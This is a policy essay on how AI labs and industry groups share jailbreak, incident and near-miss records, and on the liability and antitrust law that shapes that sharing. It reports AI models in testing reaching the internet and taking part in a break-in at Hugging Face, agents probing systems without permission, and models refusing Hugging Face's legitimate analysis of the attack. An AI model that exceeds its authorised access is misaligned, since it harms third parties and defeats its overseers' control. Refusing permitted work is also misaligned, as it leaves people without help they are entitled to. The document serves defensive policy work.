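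Most of these decisions depended on how much an attacker would gain beyond what was already available, which is also the first axis of Anthropic's severity scale. That gain can change after publication. A prompt that fails against every current model may work on one released next year, and the creators can't recall downloaded copies. Releasing prompts without the models' answers removes much of the risk for weapons topics, where the lasting danger is in the answers. A pool could release its older records in the same way, publishing jailbreak prompts once they had failed on every supported model for, say, a year. It would have to withhold prompts that still work on open models, because nobody can fix the copies of those models already in use.

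## What AI companies share with each other today

Six companies already exchange some of the records that public datasets leave out. They do it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Other groups have proposed wider exchanges, but none of these groups includes all the leading labs.

### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

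All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says it spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections. Meanwhile, it tried a simpler form of sharing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms who worked on the same problems.

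The agreement covers three kinds of information, all concerned with severe risks such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who may be behind an attempt, how it works and what traces it leaves.
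- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

An accident during a lab's own testing fits these categories less neatly. In one case, a misunderstanding with a contractor left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet, and nobody was attacking the models. Anthropic could have reported what its models did as a capability of concern, but the agreement has no obvious category for the mistake that let them do it.

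Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 policy brief, lists nine purposes for which a member may use what it receives, all limited to safety and security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. The limit should make members less worried that sharing will help a rival's business, but it would be hard to enforce. Engineers who have read a report can't forget it when they return to product work, and a filter trained on shared prompts may also refuse fewer harmless requests, which would please customers.

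Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one executive from each member company on the board. It gives the Forum's revenue for the 2025 financial year as $3 million, about a quarter of what the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme costs to run. If the six members split the whole $3 million equally, each would pay $500,000 a year. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires it to have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and to support the Forum financially for at least three years.

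### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that the Forum's members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A repository can be more useful than a report of a single jailbreak because a lab can run the whole collection against its own model and see which jailbreaks work.

The Forum also used the agreement to develop documents on good practice for handling dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing models' answers. Dual-use prompts are requests that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might make. They are a sensible subject for joint work because a filter can easily block researchers or let attackers through. In July, for example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its own systems.

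The update doesn't give the number of reports, how quickly members acted on them or how much each member contributed. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and said they had led to concrete improvements across member firms. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell whether the channel carries a report every week or a few large collections a year. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had already called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". Published contributor counts are how people learned that hardly anyone was contributing to Automated Indicator Sharing.

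Two events in 2026 suggest limits to the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it when OpenAI's staff saw models reaching the internet in late May, but Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Either OpenAI never shared the warning under the agreement, or the warning didn't reach anyone who acted on it. The first seems more likely, since OpenAI's leaders hadn't understood what the warning signs meant. In June, Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to a public dispute even though Amazon and Anthropic were both members. The Forum had no common severity scale at the time and proposed one only in November.

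The members' safeguards also still differ widely. In July 2026, sixteen months after the agreement, Adam Gleave's testing organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, whereas jailbreaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. Grok's developer is not a member of the Forum, but Google, which makes Gemini, helped found it.

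The sharing may still have worked, because a lab can learn about a defence and decide not to adopt it. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developer already uses. If those defences would be enough, Google's problem was probably not a lack of known methods, and more sharing alone would not have solved it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum argues in its May brief that people confuse three activities that need different rules. The last row of the table applies the Forum's distinction to the OpenAI incident.

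| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who tells whom | Labs, researchers and governments tell each other | A company tells an authority | The affected company's teams, with outside help if they need it |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
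| In the OpenAI incident | Warning other labs about the near misses in May | Notifying a government agency of the break-in | Hugging Face's work to stop the intruder |

The Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It wants formal reporting limited to clearly defined incidents, because a broad duty would produce so many reports that the serious ones would be hard to find. It would leave near misses mostly to voluntary sharing. It also warns that companies would tell other members less about problems if doing so triggered a legal duty to report them.

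The warning about legal duties seems right, since such a duty would make every voluntary report more burdensome. But the Forum's members would have to comply with a broad reporting law, so they have an interest in a narrow one. Leaving near misses to voluntary sharing also means relying on companies' goodwill for the records whose absence is hardest to notice.

### The case for a small club and the case against it

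The Forum gives several reasons for keeping the agreement narrow. Sharing depends on trust, it says, and companies will hold back if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. Limiting the subjects also brings together the teams that build the fixes, so they get information they can use quickly. By contrast, most of the participants whom auditors asked about Automated Indicator Sharing said they received data without enough background to act on it. A small group can also comply more easily with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may discuss.

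A small group is also less likely to leak. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking each year, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 6% with six members and about 70% with 120.

Sharing jailbreaks only among Forum members leaves other developers exposed. The universal jailbreak that CERT/CC described in 2025 worked on eight products, five of which belong to Forum members. The other three were DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's assistant. If one member had found that jailbreak and shared it only through the Forum, those three would have stayed vulnerable. Admitting their developers would raise the chance of a leak from 6% to about 9% on the same assumptions, which seems a reasonable risk to take to cover all eight products. However, those assumptions treat every member as equally likely to leak, which is doubtful for DeepSeek. Microsoft restricted what it tells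 some partners because of China's rules on reporting software flaws to the government, and Forum members would probably have a similar worry.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may need early warnings more than other developers, because they can't fix copies that people already have. A jailbreak collection would help them most before a release. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, isn't a member either, although it was the victim of the July break-in.

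Outside researchers also get little from the agreement, even though they find many of the jailbreaks. If a researcher submits a jailbreak to OpenAI's bounty programme, the programme's non-disclosure agreement may stop them from warning Google. OpenAI could presumably still share the jailbreak through the Forum, which would solve much of the problem, but the researcher would have no way of knowing whether it had done so.

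Outsiders benefit from some of the Frontier Model Forum's other work. It publishes briefs on safety practice and manages a research fund that paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test. The Forum has also proposed making some results of biological safety tests public, sharing others only with trusted experts, and keeping the rest within the company. A similar division would let it share some information from the jailbreak exchange with outsiders.

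Critics want more than that. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, called for a central organisation to pass reports of flaws to everyone affected, two weeks before the Forum announced its agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the labs to use the Forum's channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. They also want labs to share datasets that make safeguards more robust, which they compare to sharing crash data from self-driving cars. In the longer term, they would prefer their proposed clearinghouse to do this work, including hosting the datasets.

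Publishing how much members use the channel would be the easiest request to meet. The Forum could release the number of reports in each category, the number of members that contributed and the typical time to a fix, none of which would help an attacker. Naming the members that contributed least would put more pressure on them, but it might make companies less willing to stay.

The Forum says it wants to grow. In February it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, its list of news and reports up to the summer of 2026, shows no such trial and no new member since Amazon and Meta, though a trial may be running unannounced. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that these three members hope to launch something smaller by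 early 2027, a safety standards body without government oversight.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, wants to share information about incidents involving AI agents. It began in July 2026 without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). A week later, on 4 August, it published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the companies that wrote the draft.

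Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft in some detail. Developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could all take part, with government agencies as observers. Members would have to report when an AI system:

- enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
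- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report a break-in even if they had an excuse, such as having believed that the target was a simulation. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of data.

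These deadlines would have changed little after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its part in the attack a day after discovering it, well within the four-business-day deadline. Its full technical report came out a week after a 30-day deadline would have passed, but that deadline applies only to a preliminary account. The near-miss rule could have made a bigger difference. If OpenAI had been a member and the events of late May had counted as a near miss, SAFE would have received a report by early June, about seven weeks before Anthropic began its search.

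SAFE therefore falls between the Forum's categories. It is a voluntary exchange among companies, but like a reporting law, it sets fixed deadlines and defines the incidents it covers. The Forum warns that short deadlines can force companies to report before they understand what happened. The SAFE draft partly avoids this by having companies report the facts first and the repairs later.

An exchange like this may also be most useful for near misses. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that the usual channels for software flaws don't suit agents. When an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no flaw to patch or catalogue. An agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents would want to know about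 it.

SAFE's backers say they modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. These comparisons draw on two different institutions. NASA's system collects voluntary written accounts from pilots and others, and US aviation rules protect many of the people who report from penalties for honest mistakes. Official accident investigators, who don't depend on volunteers, examine flight recorders. SAFE would ask members to preserve detailed evidence, including prompts, records of what the agent did and the credentials it used, but it offers them no formal safe harbor. A company's lawyers may well advise against creating such a file and telling outsiders it exists.

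Another Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. This is weak evidence because the labs with the most to report weren't members. Those labs may also doubt the exchange's neutrality. The draft says no vendor may control the findings, but Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models and weights foundational to secure AI, and the leading closed labs compete with such models. In a separate appeal in August, OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*.

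The security of SAFE's records would depend on who reads them. If only its analysts see the confidential reports and members get recommendations, tests and detection rules, having 120 members adds little risk. The alliance was still asking for comments on the draft in early September, so the draft may change.

### MITRE's scheme and the planned AI-ISAC

MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the catalogue of software flaws, launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 with more than 15 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing it with a vetted group of members. An organisation that submits reports is considered for membership, which is a milder version of VirusTotal's rule that companies must contribute in order to receive data. Most of the founding partners use or protect AI systems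 rather than build frontier models, so the scheme is better placed to collect reports of attacks on deployed systems than findings from inside AI labs.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director. The centre would share information about AI security threats, mainly with operators of critical infrastructure such as power companies and hospitals. These operators need to know how to protect themselves, but few of them need a working jailbreak to do so.

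Progress on an AI-ISAC has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that the White House had left CISA out of a new group on AI security. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA, which was developing the AI-ISAC, now seems to have less influence over AI policy, though this doesn't rule out the center.

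A new centre for sharing AI incident data may not be necessary. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing bodies. IT-ISAC would lose some of its role to a new rival, but its members already have contracts, staff and working relationships. CISA (2025) also published a playbook for sharing AI security incidents through its existing partnership with industry. Cost matters because the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing high for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. The argument for existing bodies works well for attacks on banks or hospitals that happen to involve AI, but less well for flaws in the models themselves, because someone would still have to bring in the labs and pass each warning to every industry that uses the model.

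### The banks' exchange as a benchmark

Financial companies have exchanged warnings since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). They pool details of attacks, fraud and malicious software, and use Traffic Light Protocol labels to show who may read each item. Members have a reason to contribute because criminals who attack one bank often attack others, and they can submit reports anonymously. When attackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks shared what they were seeing through FS-ISAC, although it is hard to say how much disruption this prevented.

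FS-ISAC charges larger institutions more. In the mid-2010s, its fees ranged from about $250 a year for a small bank to about $50,000 for the largest institutions. The higher tiers included more user accounts and services. Firms that paid nothing could still receive alerts about major crises.

| Exchange | Members | What they share | Who can read it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI companies | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | The six members | Running since March 2025 |
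| SAFE | Open to companies and researchers; governments observe | Agent incidents and some near misses | SAFE receives confidential reports; the public may get summaries and guidance | Draft, open for comment in September 2026 |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Vetted organisations | Anonymised attacks and incidents | Members; anyone can submit | Launched in October 2024 |
| AI-ISAC | Not settled; aimed at critical infrastructure | AI security threats | Not settled | No completion date as of February 2026 |
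| FS-ISAC | Banks and other financial firms | Attacks, fraud, malicious software | Members, within the limits of each label | Running since 1999 |

An AI exchange could copy the free crisis alerts without much risk, since attackers could do little with a warning that models under test are reaching real systems. It could also offer small developers filters and test results for a modest fee, but it shouldn't sell access to working jailbreaks through a higher membership tier. Much of what banks exchange concerns attackers' own tools and addresses, which the attackers already know, whereas a leaked jailbreak gives new attackers something they can use. Anonymity would also protect contributors less in a group of six than in one of thousands.

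FS-ISAC's fees wouldn't cover the Forum's $3 million budget either. The six labs would pay $50,000 each, or $300,000 a year, and the Forum would need 10,800 small members paying $250 each to raise the rest. A wider AI exchange would therefore still depend on the largest labs, or on a government, for most of its money.

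## Liability, antitrust and confidentiality

A lab may stay out of an exchange on its lawyers' advice, even if it can afford the fees. A written finding about a flaw could become evidence in a lawsuit, and sending it to a competitor can raise antitrust questions. Outside researchers may have broken a lab's terms of use just by looking for the flaw.

### How a candid record becomes evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve its records, so it can't delete an awkward incident report at that point.

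Such a report matters most when a plaintiff alleges negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, skipping a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent an accident costing $100 million. If the company had reason to put the chance of that accident at 1%, the expected harm was $1 million and skipping the safeguard was defensible. If an internal report on a near miss put the chance at 5%, the expected harm was $5 million and skipping it looks negligent. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second the plaintiff can use the report to prove what the company knew.

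McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the risk of liability for companies' reluctance to share incident data. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, and hoped that companies and governments would add their own records, but after eight years they mostly hadn't. An incident report documents harm, which is the first thing a plaintiff has to establish. McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

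Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the same fear affects jailbreak reports, since a lab that acknowledges one can no longer deny knowing about the flaw. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". This is a plausible motive for ignoring reports, but reports would also go unanswered if a lab had too few staff to handle them.

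McGregor's diagnosis comes from experience and many conversations, not from a survey, and labs have other reasons to withhold findings. Even if fear of lawsuits made up half the cost of sharing in the five-lab model, removing it would barely lower the threshold when the pool rarely catches labs that withhold findings. Legal protection alone would therefore probably bring in few reports of near misses, because outsiders rarely notice when one goes unreported.

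McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Engineers might then receive a requirement to stop a test when a model reaches a live system, but no account of the test that failed to stop. Many companies already keep complaints, bug reports and similar records, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

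This plan would presumably rely on attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and on a related protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit. Both are easily lost. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, its lawyers had the security company Mandiant write a report on the causes. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had also passed it to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. A report that is useful to engineers throughout a company is therefore hard to keep privileged, and one sent to rival labs would be harder still. McGregor accepts that the arrangement needs careful design. It would also improve only the company's own products unless the company shared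 the resulting requirements. Sharing them seems feasible, because a requirement needn't describe the incident behind it.

### What secrecy would cost victims

Protecting these records could, however, deprive injured people of evidence. Someone harmed by an AI system can't see how it was trained or tested, and the developer's files may be the only proof that the developer knew of the danger. Much of the public case against Facebook over teenagers' wellbeing rested on internal research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked in 2021. The prospect of paying damages also gives a lab a reason to fix the problems it finds.

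OpenAI has sought much broader protection than a pool needs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and OpenAI later retreated from its support. Limiting liability for the harm itself would weaken labs' incentive to prevent it, and labs can share reports without such a limit.

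A narrower rule could protect only the copy in the pool. Plaintiffs couldn't demand that copy from the operator, and a lab wouldn't forfeit any existing privilege by sending it. The original would remain as open to discovery as before, so victims would lose no access to evidence. This would address labs' fear of sharing a record, but they could still be afraid to write one in the first place. Removing that fear would require protecting the original analysis too, which would deny victims some evidence they could otherwise obtain.

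Lawsuits can also produce shared knowledge. Since 1985 the Closed Claims Project, run by American anaesthetists, has pooled files from closed malpractice cases. Doctors review the files and publish the patterns they find. Insurers share their files because fewer injuries mean smaller payouts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, credits the project with helping to bring about a sharp fall in deaths while insurance became more widely available. AI insurers could copy the method, since closed files carry little further legal risk. But a case can take years to close, and by then few people may still use the model involved.

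### When competitors may exchange information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, are illegal whatever their purpose. Courts usually judge an exchange of information under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. They are most suspicious when a few large firms exchange current prices or plans. American Action Forum, a policy institute, gives the example of Agri Stats, a data service for meat processors that recently settled with the Justice Department. Agri Stats had allegedly circulated sensitive information that helped producers raise prices and cut output.

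Frontier AI also has only a few large firms, but a jailbreak report contains no prices. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement on sharing cyber threat information, which is similar to jailbreak data. They said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because details such as a malicious program's signature are technical and very different from prices or business plans. The agencies explained how they would apply existing law but did not create an exemption from it.

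The 2014 statement apparently still stands, but the agencies have withdrawn much of the related guidance. In 2023 they withdrew policy statements for health care that other industries also relied on. These included a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* criticizes the lack of a replacement and asks for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The agencies were still working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

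Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs even from joint work that clearly benefits the public. In Lawfare, Felstead suggests that antitrust agencies could state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's six members have shared jailbreaks since March 2025.

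Some safety records are more sensitive than jailbreaks. Test results for an unreleased model can reveal when it will launch and what it can do, and the running cost of a filter gives some indication of a rival's prices. An intermediary between the labs could remove such details or withhold the results until the model is released.

Members' responses to a report could matter more under antitrust law than the report itself. Labs that each decide independently to delay a model have made no agreement, but if they all agree to delay, or to stop using a contractor whose test environment failed, they have restrained competition and would need a good defence. Denying a rival warnings it needs could also look like a boycott, so a pool would be safer expelling members under a written contribution rule than by a vote of their competitors.

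### The September lawsuit and the request for a waiver

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies six days later. They allege an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable and want to represent subscribers nationwide.

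The suit is about statements on slowing AI, not about sharing safety data. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They will have to prove an agreement, and executives can publicly endorse the same idea on the same day without having made one. Still, how quickly the suit was filed gives any lab's lawyers a reason to be careful about joint decisions in a safety pool.

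Amodei had foreseen the problem, and the essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting the work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks existing law allows some coordination. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that several routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

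The request met strong opposition. Hanley and Rao called it a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some in Congress were more receptive, and senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

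In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs that agree to slow or coordinate new releases need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work endangered the public. The court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

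That precedent is a serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown but a much smaller one to a pool of jailbreaks. A lab that receives a jailbreak can still release what it likes at any price, so the pool's members don't have to argue that safety outweighs lost competition. Guidance therefore seems enough for most safety data. Its main weakness is that it doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, who can seek triple damages. Labs could reduce that exposure by notifying the agencies under a 1984 law, since extended, that limits damages against joint research ventures to actual losses, but not every exchange of incident reports would qualify as joint research.

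### What a safe harbor for researchers would cover

Outside researchers rarely need to worry about antitrust law, but they often have to ask a model for things its developer forbids, and the developer could respond by closing their accounts or, in principle, suing them. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects people who report in good faith. Many software companies make such promises to security researchers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these may not cover jailbreaks, because labs often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

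Researchers who test AI systems also face some uncertainty under criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as work on security flaws. Someone who shows that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison may not have found a security flaw in that sense. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

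In 2024 Longpre and other researchers asked labs for two promises, that they wouldn't take legal action over good-faith research and wouldn't suspend accounts for it. The second matters more from day to day, since a lab can close an account in seconds and a researcher without one can't check whether a fix works. A fuller safe harbor would also let researchers:

- keep the evidence that proves the flaw, securely and for a limited time;
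- warn other affected labs and the government immediately, which current bounty terms may forbid;
- publish a general account after an embargo.

In return, researchers would have to use their own accounts, stop once they had enough evidence, and report promptly. These conditions partly address the concern that attackers would claim to be researchers, because anyone who sells a jailbreak or keeps collecting weapon recipes has violated them. But a lab can't tell researchers from attackers before a report arrives, so it will sometimes suspend honest people and needs a quick way to restore their accounts.

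A lab can waive only its own claims. It can't rule out prosecution or a lawsuit by a third party whose data leaked, and its waiver doesn't bind other labs. Anyone reporting the jailbreak that worked on eight products in 2025 would have needed seven or eight separate waivers. A common pledge by the labs would solve much of this problem, and a statute could also cover criminal liability.

### The Patient Safety Act

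American hospitals had the problem McGregor describes before AI companies did, since a frank account of a surgical error is useful both to other surgeons and to the patient's lawyer. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports of errors, near misses and unsafe conditions, along with their own analysis, to specialist bodies called Patient Safety Organizations. The hospital and the organisation can read these reports, while other hospitals get the lessons and a national database receives versions with identities removed. Plaintiffs usually can't obtain the protected reports, but they can still get the patient's medical records.

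Hospitals take part voluntarily, for the legal protection and the analysis they get back. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added some pressure by linking larger hospitals' eligibility for certain insurance contracts to their safety systems. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a Patient Safety Organization. Nearly all of those hospitals found the arrangement valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped prevent further events, though these are the hospitals' own opinions rather than measurements of harm. Still, most eligible hospitals had joined this voluntary scheme, whereas hardly any participants in Automated Indicator Sharing contributed to it.

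Pooling the reports nationally took much longer. The health department issued its final rules in late 2008 and published the first figures from the national database in 2019, fourteen years after the Act. The organisations didn't have to submit their data to it, and many had collected data in formats that didn't match the national one. Each organisation could learn from its own members' reports, but there was little national data to analyse. An AI law that protected reports without requiring a common format could easily lead to the same problem.

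Courts have also disagreed about which documents the Act protects. In 2014 Kentucky's supreme court held that a nurse's incident report wasn't privileged, because state law required hospitals to keep such reports. The court softened its position two years later. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of adverse medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that a hospital couldn't withhold these records by placing them in its protected system. In 2024 a federal appeals court took a broader view of the privilege, holding that a document can stay privileged even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose.

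Most of these disputes arose because one document served two purposes. A hospital might write a single report both to satisfy a regulator and to learn from the error, and then claim that all of it was privileged. An AI lab would have the same problem wherever the law already requires it to record incidents. It could keep the required facts in one document and its analysis of causes in another, and send only the analysis to the protected pool. Victims would still lose access to the analysis, which often explains whether the company should have known better.

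### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government or each other. These indicators include the technical traces of an attack and methods of exploiting a flaw. The Act doesn't protect a company's internal analysis, and its antitrust exemption doesn't cover prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. Sharing with the government doesn't waive a company's existing legal privileges. Victims can still sue over the breach itself.

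The Act provided the legal basis for Automated Indicator Sharing. Few participants contributed even though they already had the liability protection that labs now ask for, so liability can't have been the main obstacle. It may be a larger obstacle for AI labs, because an AI incident report often describes what the company's own product did, while an indicator usually describes what an attacker did.

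It is uncertain how far the Act covers AI. It defines security controls as protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. That definition covers a prompt that makes an AI agent hand over private files, but probably not a jailbreak that gets weapon instructions out of a chatbot, because the system still works and nobody's data leaks. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an exchange for security companies, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI needs, but he would add terms for problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

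The Act lapsed in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest stopgap funding bill keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Government funding runs out on the same day, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, describes another stopgap, lasting until February or March, as the most likely outcome. Congress could extend the Act again in that bill, but it would have to do so within days.

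A long-term renewal of the information sharing law has support from both parties and from the administration's cyber officials. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, asked for ten more years. The House version of the defence bill grants this, but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, first wants provisions against government pressure on social media companies. The legal protection for sharing threat data therefore depends on a dispute that has little to do with such sharing.

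Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing since the first expiry, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, because existing exchanges can rely on contracts and habits that a new AI pool would not have. Trout and colleagues also want a long-term renewal, to make the planned AI-ISAC possible.

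### Which protection each record needs

No single shield would suit all six kinds of record. The table matches each with its main legal risk.

| Kind of record | Main legal risk in sharing it | Protection that fits | What courts should still be able to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident reports | Little, since plaintiffs can already read them | None | Everything |
| Near misses | Proof that the lab knew of a danger | Privilege for the analysis, with a time limit | Logs and other original facts |
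| Red-team findings | For labs, proof of knowledge; for outsiders, breach of terms | Protection for the pool's copy; researcher safe harbor | The lab's originals, and the date it received an outside report |
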